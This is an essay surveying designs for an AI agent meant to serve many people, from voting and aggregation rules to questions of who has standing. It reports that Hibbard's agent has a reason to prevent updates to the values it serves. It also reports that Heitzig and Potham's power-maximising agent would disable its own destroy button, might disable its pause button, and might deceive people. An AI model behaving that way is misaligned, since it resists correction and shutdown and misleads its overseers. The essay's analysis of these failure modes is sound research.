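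Charging people can get round this difficulty. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their preferences impose on everyone else. Without Chloe, the others would get concerts, and their dissatisfaction would total 8. With her, they get the study room and their total rises to 13, so she pays 5. Dev pays 3 by the same calculation, and Ana and Ben pay nothing. If Ana exaggerated enough to get concerts, she would save 6 points of dissatisfaction but pay 10. The agent can then use the total rule and still expect honest reports. However, the scheme assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone, so it would give a rich resident's wishes more weight than a poor resident's.

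### People who disagree about the facts

Honest people who know what they want may still disagree about what an option would lead to. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians with opposed ideologies considering a reform. If international events go one way, the reform is worth 30 to the left-winger and −70 to the right-winger. If events go the other way, the values are reversed. Keeping the present policy is worth 0 to both.

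Suppose each politician is 80% sure that events will go their own way. Each expects the reform to be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so both support it. But its total value is 30 − 70 = −40 whatever happens. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity, because it exists only when people's differing beliefs cancel out their differing aims. An agent therefore cannot both respect the two politicians' wishes and avoid a certain loss.

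Kurata and Nakamura show that a similar problem can arise even if the politicians have the same beliefs. Suppose both think that the probability of events favouring the left-winger is between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither will say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform, since each would benefit from the reform at some probabilities in that range. Society would be wrong to treat their shared hesitation as a reason to favour the reform, because the total is still −40 at every probability.

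Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities avoids this problem by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, showed that if people's probabilities differ, a planner who ranks options by expected value can respect every unanimous preference only by following a single person's preferences.

A planner may be unable to respect every unanimous preference without ignoring someone, even when people's beliefs are vague. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find many probabilities possible but some more plausible than others, and assumes that for each person there is some pair of outcomes that only that person cares about. The planner can then respect every unanimous preference without ignoring anyone only if there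 is a probability that everyone considers most plausible, so it is not enough for people's beliefs to be nearly the same.

The usual solution is to respect unanimity only when people want the same outcomes. The planner then takes a weighted sum of what people want and separately averages their beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura add that the planner should not discard any combination of the probabilities that people find plausible. Suppose two people both value a reform at 30 if events go well and −70 if they go badly, so that it needs a 70% chance of success to break even. One puts the chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is convinced that the reform is at least as good as the present policy. A planner that adopted only the figure of 0.8 would be convinced, so Kurata and Nakamura's rule forbids relying on that figure alone.

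An AI that knows the facts better than the people it serves could use its own probabilities instead of an average of theirs. It would then count only what people want and ignore their mistaken predictions. This seems right for the two politicians, but the agent would sometimes have to overrule everyone it serves. It would also have to separate people's wants from their beliefs, which their behaviour alone does not reveal. If Chloe votes against concerts, she may dislike music, or she may like music but expect the amplifiers to be too loud. An agent that knows the amplifiers are quiet should count her objection only if she dislikes music, and it cannot tell that from her vote.

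## Designs proposed for an agent that serves everyone

None of the well-known designs for an AI that serves many people explicitly aims to minimise dissatisfaction. A few would have the same effect, because maximising satisfaction and minimising dissatisfaction lead to the same choices when the people and their preferences are fixed. The rest measure something else, such as what people would want if they were better informed, or how many things they can do. Every design has to specify what to measure, how to combine the results and what the agent does when it doesn't know something, and each has a weakness in at least one of these.

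### Hibbard's agent

The closest match is the two-stage agent that Hibbard (2015) proposes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The first stage, which cannot act, watches people deal with each other and with simple assistants that each talk to one person, and it learns a model of the world that includes all those people. The second stage can act, and it uses its model of each person to judge possible futures, because there are far too many for real people to consider. Each modelled person explores a future in a simulation and gives it a value between 0 and 1.

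The agent then takes the average. With some notation left out, Hibbard's equation 7.11 is

$$u(z') = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} u_d(h_x)\bigl(h_d(z')\bigr).$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive now, $z'$ is a possible future, and $h_d(z')$ is what happens to person $d$ in it. The term $u_d(h_x)$ represents $d$'s values at an earlier point, $h_x$, which Hibbard sets to the present when the agent decides what to do. The agent therefore judges the future by people's present values, so it gains nothing by altering their brains to make them easier to please. Creating easily pleased people does not help it either, because they would not be in $D$. Anyone who dies stays in the average with a value of 0.

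This is the repair that counts only present preferences, worked out in detail, so Hibbard's agent follows the total rule.

He also considers a variant inspired by Rawls, equation 7.14, which replaces the average with the lowest value that anyone gives:

$$u(z') = \min_{d \in D} u_d(h_x)\bigl(h_d(z')\bigr).$$

If everyone gives their ideal a value of 1, this is the worst-off rule. Hibbard doubts that the rule is politically realistic, because even the most progressive societies do not help only their least contented members. An inconsolable person would also take up the agent's attention, as the resident with chronic pain did. If a dead person keeps a value of 0, nothing the agent does can raise the minimum, but if the agent drops the dead from the calculation, it has a reason to let the least contented person die.

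Hibbard settles on a compromise, equation 7.15, which passes each value through a function $f$ that rises more steeply at the bottom of the scale than at the top, and then averages the results. He compares its role to that of progressive taxation, but does not say which function to use. The table shows the results of two candidate functions for the hall, with the residents' values divided by ten.

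| Use of the hall | Average (7.11) | Lowest value (7.14) | Average of $\sqrt{u}$ | Average of $1-(1-u)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 0.575 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Study room | 0.675 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Market | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The agent chooses the study room if $f$ is the square root, and the market if $f$ is the other function, which is equivalent to the sum of squares. Each function is a questionable fit for Hibbard's conditions on $f$ at one end of the scale, but this makes no difference here. So the compromise leaves the hardest part of the decision to whoever picks $f$.

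Under partial information, the agent weights each future by the probability its model assigns to it, so its choices depend on the model. Hibbard admits that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe, and that nothing rigorous justifies adding up different people's values. He limits each person's values to the range from 0 to 1 as his version of one person, one vote. He calls the design "very intrusive" because the agent has to observe people closely enough to predict what each would say about futures they have never imagined.

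Hibbard wants the agent to relearn people's values regularly, because a world run on the values of past centuries would be a catastrophe. But an agent that maximises people's current values has a reason to prevent the next update. To deal with this, he proposes another architecture in which the agent models itself.

Chakraborty and colleagues have since applied a version of the worst-off rule to training language models. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), they group people by the comparisons they make, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. In their tests, this helped minority groups without making the majority worse off. Like the method Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffees, it protects groups rather than individuals, so someone whose wishes are unusual within their group can still do badly. It also has to assume that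 a point of reward is worth the same in every group.

### Learning what people want

Hibbard's agent learns its model before it acts, whereas Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes a machine that keeps learning while it helps. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The machine starts out uncertain and treats whatever the person does as evidence of them. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let the person switch it off, because a person who reaches for the switch is probably preventing something they don't want.

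In theory, assistance games handle ignorance better than Hibbard's design. But as Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, these games assume that a true utility function exists and that the machine can identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any preferences, which makes the second condition hard to meet.

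An assistance agent that serves several people also needs a rule for aggregating their preferences, and the natural one is to sum them. If the agent learned everyone's preferences and weighted them equally, it would follow the total rule. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a household robot that might result. Its owner comes home hungry after a hard day, and the robot tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. The robot may be right about where it can do the most good, but its owner is unlikely to buy another one.

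People also behave differently once they know that the machine is adding up what they seem to want. Fickinger and colleagues study this in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their main example, people first choose among options for themselves while the machine watches, and the machine then chooses to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone could mislead it by picking an option they don't like, but they would have to live with that choice during the first stage. This discourages exaggeration without any payments, but only when pretending leaves people worse off. A resident who fills in a form about the hall loses nothing by exaggerating.

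Armstrong responded to his proof with a 2019 research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. It starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes between two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Chloe makes one when she compares an evening at her desk with drums coming through the wall to the same evening without them. The agent would collect many partial preferences, work out what they refer to in the real world, and combine them into one utility function. Where they conflict, it would use weights and Chloe's own preferences about which of her preferences should prevail.

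Armstrong's agenda concerns a single person, so it supplies the inputs for a rule that combines people's preferences but does not specify the rule. He aims for a result good enough to avoid disaster and does not think a single correct answer exists. Someone would still have to read people's mental models and distinguish preferences from passing thoughts. Two reasonable ways of combining the same comparisons could also give Chloe different scores for concerts, 9 with one method and 5 with the other.

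### Weights that follow people's forecasts

Negotiable reinforcement learning addresses a different kind of ignorance, in which the people themselves disagree about the facts. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) ask how a machine should act for several people, whom they call principals, if no other policy would look better to one of them without looking worse to another. Each principal judges policies by their own beliefs. The answer is that the machine must change the principals' weights as it learns. After a series of observations $o$, the weight of principal $i$ is

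$$w_i \cdot P_i(o),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight at the start and $P_i(o)$ is the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to those observations. People who predicted well gain influence.

Suppose the council will soon vote on a new bus route. Ana and Ben think the chance of approval is 90%, and Chloe and Dev think it is 30%. All four start with equal weights. If the council approves the route, Ana and Ben's preferences count three times as much as Chloe and Dev's, and the hall is used for concerts. If the council rejects it, Chloe and Dev's preferences count seven times as much, and the hall becomes a study room.

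| | Expected dissatisfaction, coin toss between concerts and study room | Expected dissatisfaction, decision by the council vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben (each) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Chloe | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Dev | 4.5 | 3.1 |

Given their own beliefs, all four residents prefer this arrangement to a coin toss. This makes the design an attractive way to get rivals to share one machine instead of each building their own. But the residents' agreement is spurious in the same way as the two politicians' agreement. If approval is in fact 90% likely, the arrangement's expected total is 16.6, compared with 15 for the coin toss.

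An agent that minimised dissatisfaction would have little reason to adopt such weights, because the bus route has nothing to do with how much Chloe minds concerts. After ten forecasts as bad as this one, her preferences would count about 1/59,000 as much as Ana's, even though nobody would have learned anything new about what either of them wants.

### Acting only where people agree

A more cautious agent could leave contested questions alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky described one such design, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. The agent predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. It acts on these wishes to the extent that they agree, and it needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it.

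If Chloe objects to concerts only because she overestimates the noise, her extrapolated wish would not include the objection. The agent would then serve a preference she doesn't yet have, which could leave her dissatisfied by the measure used so far. When the agent cannot predict what someone would want, Yudkowsky would have it treat the uncertainty as a lack of agreement and act less.

The weak point is the extrapolation, because someone has to choose how to do it, as Gloor objected to Metzinger. It is also far from clear that people's wishes would converge. If they did, they might converge on something terrible, which is the problem hostile preferences pose.

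Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reach a similar restriction from welfare economics, without extrapolating anything. They separate direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A recommendation system that polarises a country while maximising engagement as its owner wished is directly but not socially aligned. Ideally, a socially aligned system would maximise a complete measure of social welfare. Since this is unattainable, they propose using a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves the rest unranked.

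On the strictest reading, the ordering contains only rankings that nobody objects to. For the hall, it would rule out the car park, since all four residents prefer the study room. It could not rank concerts, the study room and the market against each other, because the residents disagree about every pair. The agent needs no interpersonal comparisons, which is an advantage, but it can settle only the easy part of the decision.

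Doing nothing also favours some people over others. If the hall stays closed until the agent finds agreement, Dev gets exactly what he most wants and the others get no say. Korinek and Balwit do not expect the ordering to be enough on its own, and look to laws, markets and social norms to deal with conflicts between people.

### Increasing what people are able to do

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an agent that considers every goal people might have and tries to keep as many as possible within reach, which avoids the question of what people want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) sets out the objective, an algorithm and a first test, and their 2026 paper derives a revised version from axioms.

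The calculation starts with one person $h$ and one possible goal $g$, which is simply a set of states of the world. The agent estimates $V_h(g)$, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they had it. The estimate takes account of the person's habits and mistakes, and of the way other people are likely to behave. The person's power is then

$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^2.$$

Someone who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so two options give one bit and eight give three. Squaring the probabilities gives a higher score to reliable outcomes. Being able to choose between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while being able to choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, is worth none.

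The agent combines people's power at each moment into a score:

$$U = -\Bigl(\sum_h 2^{-W_h}\Bigr)^{1.1}.$$

When people can reach their goals with certainty, $2^{-W_h}$ is one divided by the number of goals that person can reach. Suppose Ana can reach eight goals and Chloe two. The sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. Giving Chloe two more goals would lower it to 0.375, whereas giving Ana a hundred more would lower it only to about 0.51, so the agent would help Chloe. The exponent of 1.1 makes the agent somewhat reluctant to accept a bad period in exchange for a good one.

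Finally, the agent adds up the scores over time, giving slightly less weight to later ones, and chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the expected total. In the 2025 test, if one action had half the expected loss of another, the agent was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to choose it. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximisation because their metric has surely missed some aspects of power, and a full maximiser might drive those to extremes.

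They chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice. If two people have at least two options each, no gain to one can justify reducing the other to a single option. The protection is weaker against groups. If three people have two options each, reducing one person to a single option lowers the sum if the other two end up with more than four options each. Heitzig and Potham show in the 2026 paper that multiplying $W_h$ by a number $\xi$ in the formula protects the last choice against gains to as many as $2^\xi - 1$ other people who started with two options each. Protecting one person against a million others would take a $\xi$ of about 20, at which point the agent nearly follows the worst-off rule.

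This formula resembles minimising dissatisfaction, although it doesn't use anyone's actual preferences. Each person adds a quantity that falls towards zero as they gain power, and the agent tries to keep the sum small. The 2026 paper has an axiom that adding an all-powerful person should change nothing, just as a perfectly satisfied person adds nothing to total dissatisfaction. Every additional person with limited power therefore makes the score worse. If the agent could choose who exists, it would prefer fewer people, and if it stopped counting the dead, it would have a reason to kill. Heitzig and Potham keep the population fixed in their model, and expect questions of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

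### What the power-maximising agent would do

In several small worked examples, the objective produces behaviour that most people would want from an assistant. The agent limits how many options it offers, because a person who often errs is less likely to reach any particular goal on a long menu. If $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want, the best number of options under the formula above is $e^\beta - 1$, or about six when $\beta$ is 2.

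The agent also asks people to confirm orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and values a result 1% less for every step of delay. The 2026 formula puts the person's discounted chance of getting what they want at 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two. Two confirmations came out best in the 2025 version because it left out the delay that successful confirmations cause.

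The agent prefers to commit in advance to how it will respond. For example, if it has two buttons and labels them with what they do, people can press the one they want instead of guessing. So even an agent that never asks what anyone's goal is has a reason to become one that follows instructions.

More worryingly, an agent that controlled its own pause and destroy buttons would usually disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It would normally leave the pause button working, but not if it expected people to use either button too often or thought they relied on it too heavily. It might also deceive people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power as the metric measures it. That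 offers little reassurance if the metric or the agent's model of the world is wrong, which is when people most need the destroy button.

The learning experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and a green square. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach the square, and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This supports the claim that an agent can be useful without knowing what people want. But because the grid held only one person, the experiment could not test the rule for combining people's power, the part of the design that matters most for serving everyone. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

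In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent that empowers one person affects others nearby. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in thousands of grids with different arrangements of walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how strongly the user's actions influence what happens next. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than they would have had with a reference assistant. An office example would be a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving fewer for everyone else.

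In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the assistant was directly aligned but not socially aligned. Heitzig and Potham's agent would also count the bystander, so it would have a reason to leave some of the rooms free. On the same grids, the rate also varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that a better objective could reconcile the interests of user and bystander. Their simulated users and bystanders did not adapt to the assistant, whereas real colleagues would.

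The most serious problem with the power objective is that all goals count equally. A hall with stackable chairs allows many seating plans, and each could be somebody's goal. An agent that counted them all might value the chairs above Chloe's chance to study. The result depends on how finely the agent's model divides up the world and which goals it includes, and Heitzig and Potham name both as possible sources of failure. They also suggest a compromise in which the agent starts by treating all goals alike and then gives more weight to those that people turn out to have. That would reduce the problem of the chairs but bring back the need to infer what people want.

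### Norms in place of a total

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for a better total. They object that optimising everyone's aggregate preferences is intractable and goes against incentives. If the town has to make a hundred yes-or-no decisions that affect one another, for example, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and each resident may have preferences among all of them. Companies have an incentive to build systems for the people who pay for them, and Russell's robot illustrates how customers might react to one that serves everybody equally.

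They also argue that a single total does not suit the variety of things people use AI for. They favour norms negotiated separately for each role, because people expect different things of a tutor, a medical adviser and a booking system. A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, regardless of what its user prefers at the moment. There would be many AI systems with limited duties, and none would have to maximise humanity's preferences.

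For the hall, the residents might agree, without calculating anything, on a booking system that alternates between concerts and study evenings. Over the year, dissatisfaction would average 3 each for Ana and Ben and 4.5 each for Chloe and Dev. The total is 15, which is 2 more than with a permanent study room. But the highest score is 4.5, lower than with any permanent use, and the sum of squares is 58.5, compared with 66 for the market, which has the lowest sum of squares of the permanent uses.

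This example also suggests the best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. We can judge norms by total dissatisfaction without having a machine minimise it, just as a government can judge a tax by its effect on welfare without calculating each citizen's welfare. The intractability objection is then much weaker. A standard like this seems necessary because people can negotiate bad norms. If Ana and Ben had been better at bargaining, they might have got concerts every night, and the neighbour who wasn't invited to the meeting would have had no say.

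The objection about incentives also applies to norms, since a company has as little reason to accept a norm that protects bystanders as to build a machine that counts their preferences. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment generally needs outside intervention, and that seems true whether the target is norms or preferences.

Hibbard offers a further argument against norms, which is that written rules are always ambiguous and human judges could never resolve all the ambiguous cases an AI would meet. He based this partly on the failure of translation programs that relied on rules written by linguists. The argument is weaker now that AI systems can interpret norms stated in ordinary language, although they still need another basis for deciding when a norm gives no clear answer.

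Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their broad survey is not meant to be decisive on any one point, but they make a strong case against having one powerful machine maximise everyone's preferences. The same arguments are weaker against measuring dissatisfaction at all, since people negotiating a norm need some way to find out whom it leaves badly off.

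## Whose preferences count, and which of them

Suppose Dev lives outside the town and the agent leaves him off its list. For Ana, Ben and Chloe alone, the totals are 9 for concerts, 12 for the study room and 13 for the market. Under the total rule, the choice moves from the study room to concerts, although nobody's preferences have changed and Dev minds the concerts as much as before. (The worst-off rule and the sum of squares choose the market with or without him.)

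The agent cannot work out from the scores whether Dev belongs on the list. For that it needs a principle of standing.

### Five principles of standing

The narrowest version of the goal usually counts only the preferences of the system's users. Their wishes are the easiest for it to learn, and many uses of AI, such as drafting a letter or practising French, barely affect anyone else. Counting only users works badly when they use the system on other people. If a landlord screens tenants with an AI, the landlord is its only user, so the applicants' wish for a home would not count.

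Owners have a claim to have their preferences counted because they pay for the system and usually answer for the damage it does. Few people would object if a robot lawnmower served only its owner. But an owner whose AI ran the town's water, roads and hospital would be governing people who had never agreed to it.

Citizens already share institutions for settling disputes, and they can hold whoever runs the system to account. The hard case is Dev, who has no vote in the town but lives close enough to hear the drums.

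Counting everyone affected would mean counting Dev. Baum connects this principle to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the slogan "no taxation without representation". But who is affected depends on what gets decided. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the group must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. That seems absurd for voting, but it matters less for the total rule. Someone who doesn't care what happens to the hall has the same score for every use, so adding her cannot change the choice.

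The broadest view counts every being that can suffer or have preferences. Jeremy Bentham gave the classic argument in 1789, when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. The hardest cases are beings that might have only one of the two capacities. A machine might pursue goals without feeling anything, while a newborn feels pain but has few preferences beyond wanting it to stop. If dissatisfaction is measured as the shortfall between what a being wants and what it gets, the machine's could be larger than the newborn's.

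An agent meant to minimise dissatisfaction has no reason to ignore anyone who can be dissatisfied, so it seems natural to start with the longest list of whose preferences count. Shorter lists make more sense for systems with limited power. An AI French tutor, for example, can consider only its pupil because other people and the law protect everyone else.

### Voting on who may vote

If the people concerned vote on who has standing, someone must already have chosen the voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on whether to include Dev. Ana and Ben vote no, because leaving him out gets them their concerts, and he stays out by two votes to one. If Dev votes too, the result is a tie.

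Using scores instead of votes to decide whether to include Dev doesn't help. Leaving him out leads to concerts, and including him leads to the study room. The three residents' total dissatisfaction is 9 with concerts and 12 with the study room, so by their scores he should be left out. When his score is added, the totals are 17 for concerts and 13 for the study room, so he should be included. Each list is therefore supported by the scores of the people on it. This always happens under the total rule, because the rule picks the option with the lowest total for the people on the list.

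A list of people whose preferences count can still grow if the people on it want others added. Baum notes that women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. But if an agent relied on this, outsiders would depend on the goodwill of the people its designers listed first.

### Children and dangerous people

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. The usual reason for denying children the vote is that they lack the judgement to choose a government, but they don't need that judgement for an AI to count their preferences. A five-year-old who is terrified of dogs has a preference that the AI can take into account without asking her to approve its plans.

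Baum thinks leaving children out may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. He also points out that young people tend to be more accepting of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. An agent that let hostile parents speak for their gay teenager would therefore serve him badly, and he is probably among the children who most need to be counted directly.

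The opposite worry is that including people with violent or antisocial aims could corrupt the result. Baum mentions people who might teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously, and compares excluding them to barring convicted criminals from voting, as some democracies do. But someone must define the excluded group, and such definitions change. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

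Excluding people because they have dangerous preferences would also exclude their harmless ones. A murderer with toothache has the same interest in seeing a dentist as anyone else, and an agent that ignored all his preferences could leave him in pain or use him for experiments. It seems better to include him and ask which of his preferences should count.

### People who do not exist yet

An agent cannot consult people who will live a century from now, even though it can count their preferences. It can be fairly confident that they will want clean water, but much less confident that they will want concerts. Baum suggests that people alive today might act as proxies for them, as in proposals for representing future generations in parliaments. Someone would have to choose the proxies and check that they weren't simply promoting their own wishes.

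Not everyone would count future people's preferences. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 considered it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise starts from what humans alive now would want. How much later generations count then depends on how much the present one would care about them.

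If future people count, they can outweigh present people by number alone. Suppose repairs to the hall would add 27 points of dissatisfaction in total among the present residents and spare each later resident a tenth of a point. The agent should order the repairs if it expects more than 270 later residents. Worldwide, about 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a million years, future people would outnumber those alive now by about 16,000 to one, and their proxies would hold more than 99.99% of the total weight.

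One way to keep future people from outweighing the living is to cap their combined weight at, say, half of the total. But the more future people there were, the less each would count, which is hard to justify to any of them. Leaving them out seems worse, because the agent could then poison the soil for everyone born after next year.

Counting future people also gives the agent a reason to prevent their births, as antifrustrationism implies. The agent could count only people who will exist whatever it does, but Derek Parfit argued that even modest changes in policy affect who meets whom, and so who is born. After a few generations, hardly anyone would count under this rule.

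### Animals

Baum imagines robots running a factory farm. If they learned their values only from the managers, they might treat the animals worse than human workers do, because some workers feel empathy. If they learned from the livestock too, they might find ways to treat the animals better without producing less meat. They might also conclude that they should set the animals free.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) proposes that a superintelligence should directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds. He argues that this would make suffering on an astronomical scale much less likely than it would be under a design based on human wishes alone.

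The main alternative is to protect animals through the people who care about them. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* quotes such an argument from Yudkowsky's account of extrapolated volition. Once a superintelligence could provide for people in other ways, few would gain much from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This seems plausible for factory farms, but it is less reassuring for animals few people think about, such as shrimp or wild mice, whose suffering might continue because nobody objected strongly enough.

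Direct standing could let very numerous animals outweigh humans. A commenter on *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* objected that sentience has no clear lower cutoff and asked whether an ant would count equally. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. Even if an ant's preferences had a millionth of the weight of a human's, ants would outweigh humanity by more than two to one. A small error in the weight could therefore lead an agent to serve insects instead of people.

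Animals reveal some of their preferences through what they do. Researchers have compared how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest box with how heavy a door she will push to reach food. But this only compares the hen's own preferences with each other. The agent would still need an interpersonal comparison, here between species, to weigh her preference for a nest box against a person's preference for cheaper eggs.

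### AI systems

Baum describes two opposed views on giving standing to AI systems. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard would grant legal standing to any system that has complex interaction skills, is conscious of itself and can work for a group's benefit. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people should not build machines that deserve standing. His advice would avoid the question of standing only if developers could recognise such a machine before building it.

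In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some systems might realistically become conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, so companies should start assessing their own systems. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do.

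Baum suggested that it might be possible to infer an AI's ethical views quite precisely from its source code. This looks harder for today's language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers instead of readable instructions. Asking the models about their views is not much better, because they learned to talk about wishes and feelings from human text.

Even a machine that clearly deserved standing could be copied. Suppose a booking program mildly prefers the market, so its dissatisfaction is 0 with the market and 1 with either concerts or the study room. With one copy on the list, the study room still wins, with a total dissatisfaction of 14 to the market's 16. With four copies, the study room's total rises to 17 while the market's stays at 16, so the market wins. Anyone who could run the program could therefore change the result by starting three more copies.

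Baum sees no easy answer. Letting the machines vote could hand them control, but excluding them merely because they would win resembles apartheid, where a white minority denied the black majority the vote. Making all copies share one person's weight would remove the incentive to create more. But if copies can feel pain, it would also treat the pain of a million as no worse than the pain of one. It would also require a rule for when two copies have become different enough to count separately.

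*A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, which Pumo presents as extremely speculative, bases moral standing on agency instead of sentience. On this view, the survival of an easily copied agent matters less in an emergency, because losing one copy closes off fewer possibilities. This is a reasonable way to decide which of two agents to rescue, but it gives little guidance on how much weight each copy's wishes should have while all of them are running.

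### Mistaken preferences

An AI that counts someone's preferences need not count every one of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. An agent that stops him is serving his preferences, because he wants gin.

*Alignment*, by Moore and Gottlieb, quotes a more general version of the question from Gabriel and colleagues (2024), who ask whether an assistant should follow instructions based on false information. Harsanyi's answer was to count what he called true preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

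The petrol case is easy because the man would agree as soon as someone told him. Careful reasoning can also change what people value, and it is less clear that the agent should act on the changed values. Baum gives the example of David Benatar, a philosopher who concluded after reflection that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want this before he thought hard about it, and believes that idealising his views made them worse. Benatar would presumably say that he had corrected a mistake. Neither can settle the dispute by appealing to Benatar's preferences, because they disagree about whether to use his earlier or later ones.

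The method of reflection matters too. Yudkowsky proposes that people's idealised selves develop together, because he expects social life to make them kinder. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. When there is time, the agent can avoid choosing a method by giving the person the facts and letting them decide. This would not work for future people, who cannot be asked, or in an emergency, such as when someone is about to swallow petrol.

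### Preferences that conflict within one person

A person can know all the facts and still want incompatible things. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) model a person as a set of parts with different wishes and a process that turns those wishes into actions. They argue that most proposals for aligning AI implicitly favour either the parts or the process.

If the AI serves the output of the process, it does what the person asks. If someone asks for help to be more productive, the AI might make them care less about friends, family and sport. If it serves the parts, it may overrule the request. If a user asks it to book a couple's holiday, it might calculate that the user would want to leave the relationship after years of reflection, and book somewhere horrible to start a quarrel.

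An AI could also ask people which of their wishes they would rather act on. But a person may have several stable combinations of wishes and opinions about those wishes, and the AI would have to choose among them. The AI could instead give more weight to the parts of a person whose beliefs best predict events, as negotiable reinforcement learning does with separate people. Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel, because a part's values could disappear just because its beliefs were less accurate.

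Inner conflict gives an agent that minimises dissatisfaction another reason to change what people want. Someone who wants both a demanding career and long afternoons with their children will be partly dissatisfied in nearly any life available to them. The agent could reduce that dissatisfaction by weakening one of the wishes, just as it could talk Chloe out of minding concerts. A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem* proposed that one of the AI's own goals should be to leave decisions about values to people where possible. That would protect the person's right to keep wanting both, but would leave total dissatisfaction higher.

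### Preferences about other people's lives

Many preferences are about what other people do or receive. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences and argued that counting them amounts to counting some people twice. For example, if residents who never swim support a swimming pool because they like swimmers, the swimmers' wishes gain extra weight. Those wishes lose weight if the residents oppose the pool because they despise swimmers.

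Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how preferences about what other people do conflict with even a minimal right to decide private matters for oneself. A prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the libertine reads the book, even though both would prefer the prude to read it.

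An agent following the total rule would never leave the book with the libertine, since giving it to the prude lowers both men's dissatisfaction scores. If the agent ignored the men's preferences about each other, it would let the libertine read the book. Both answers have some appeal, which is a reason to doubt that one rule about external preferences can be right for every case.

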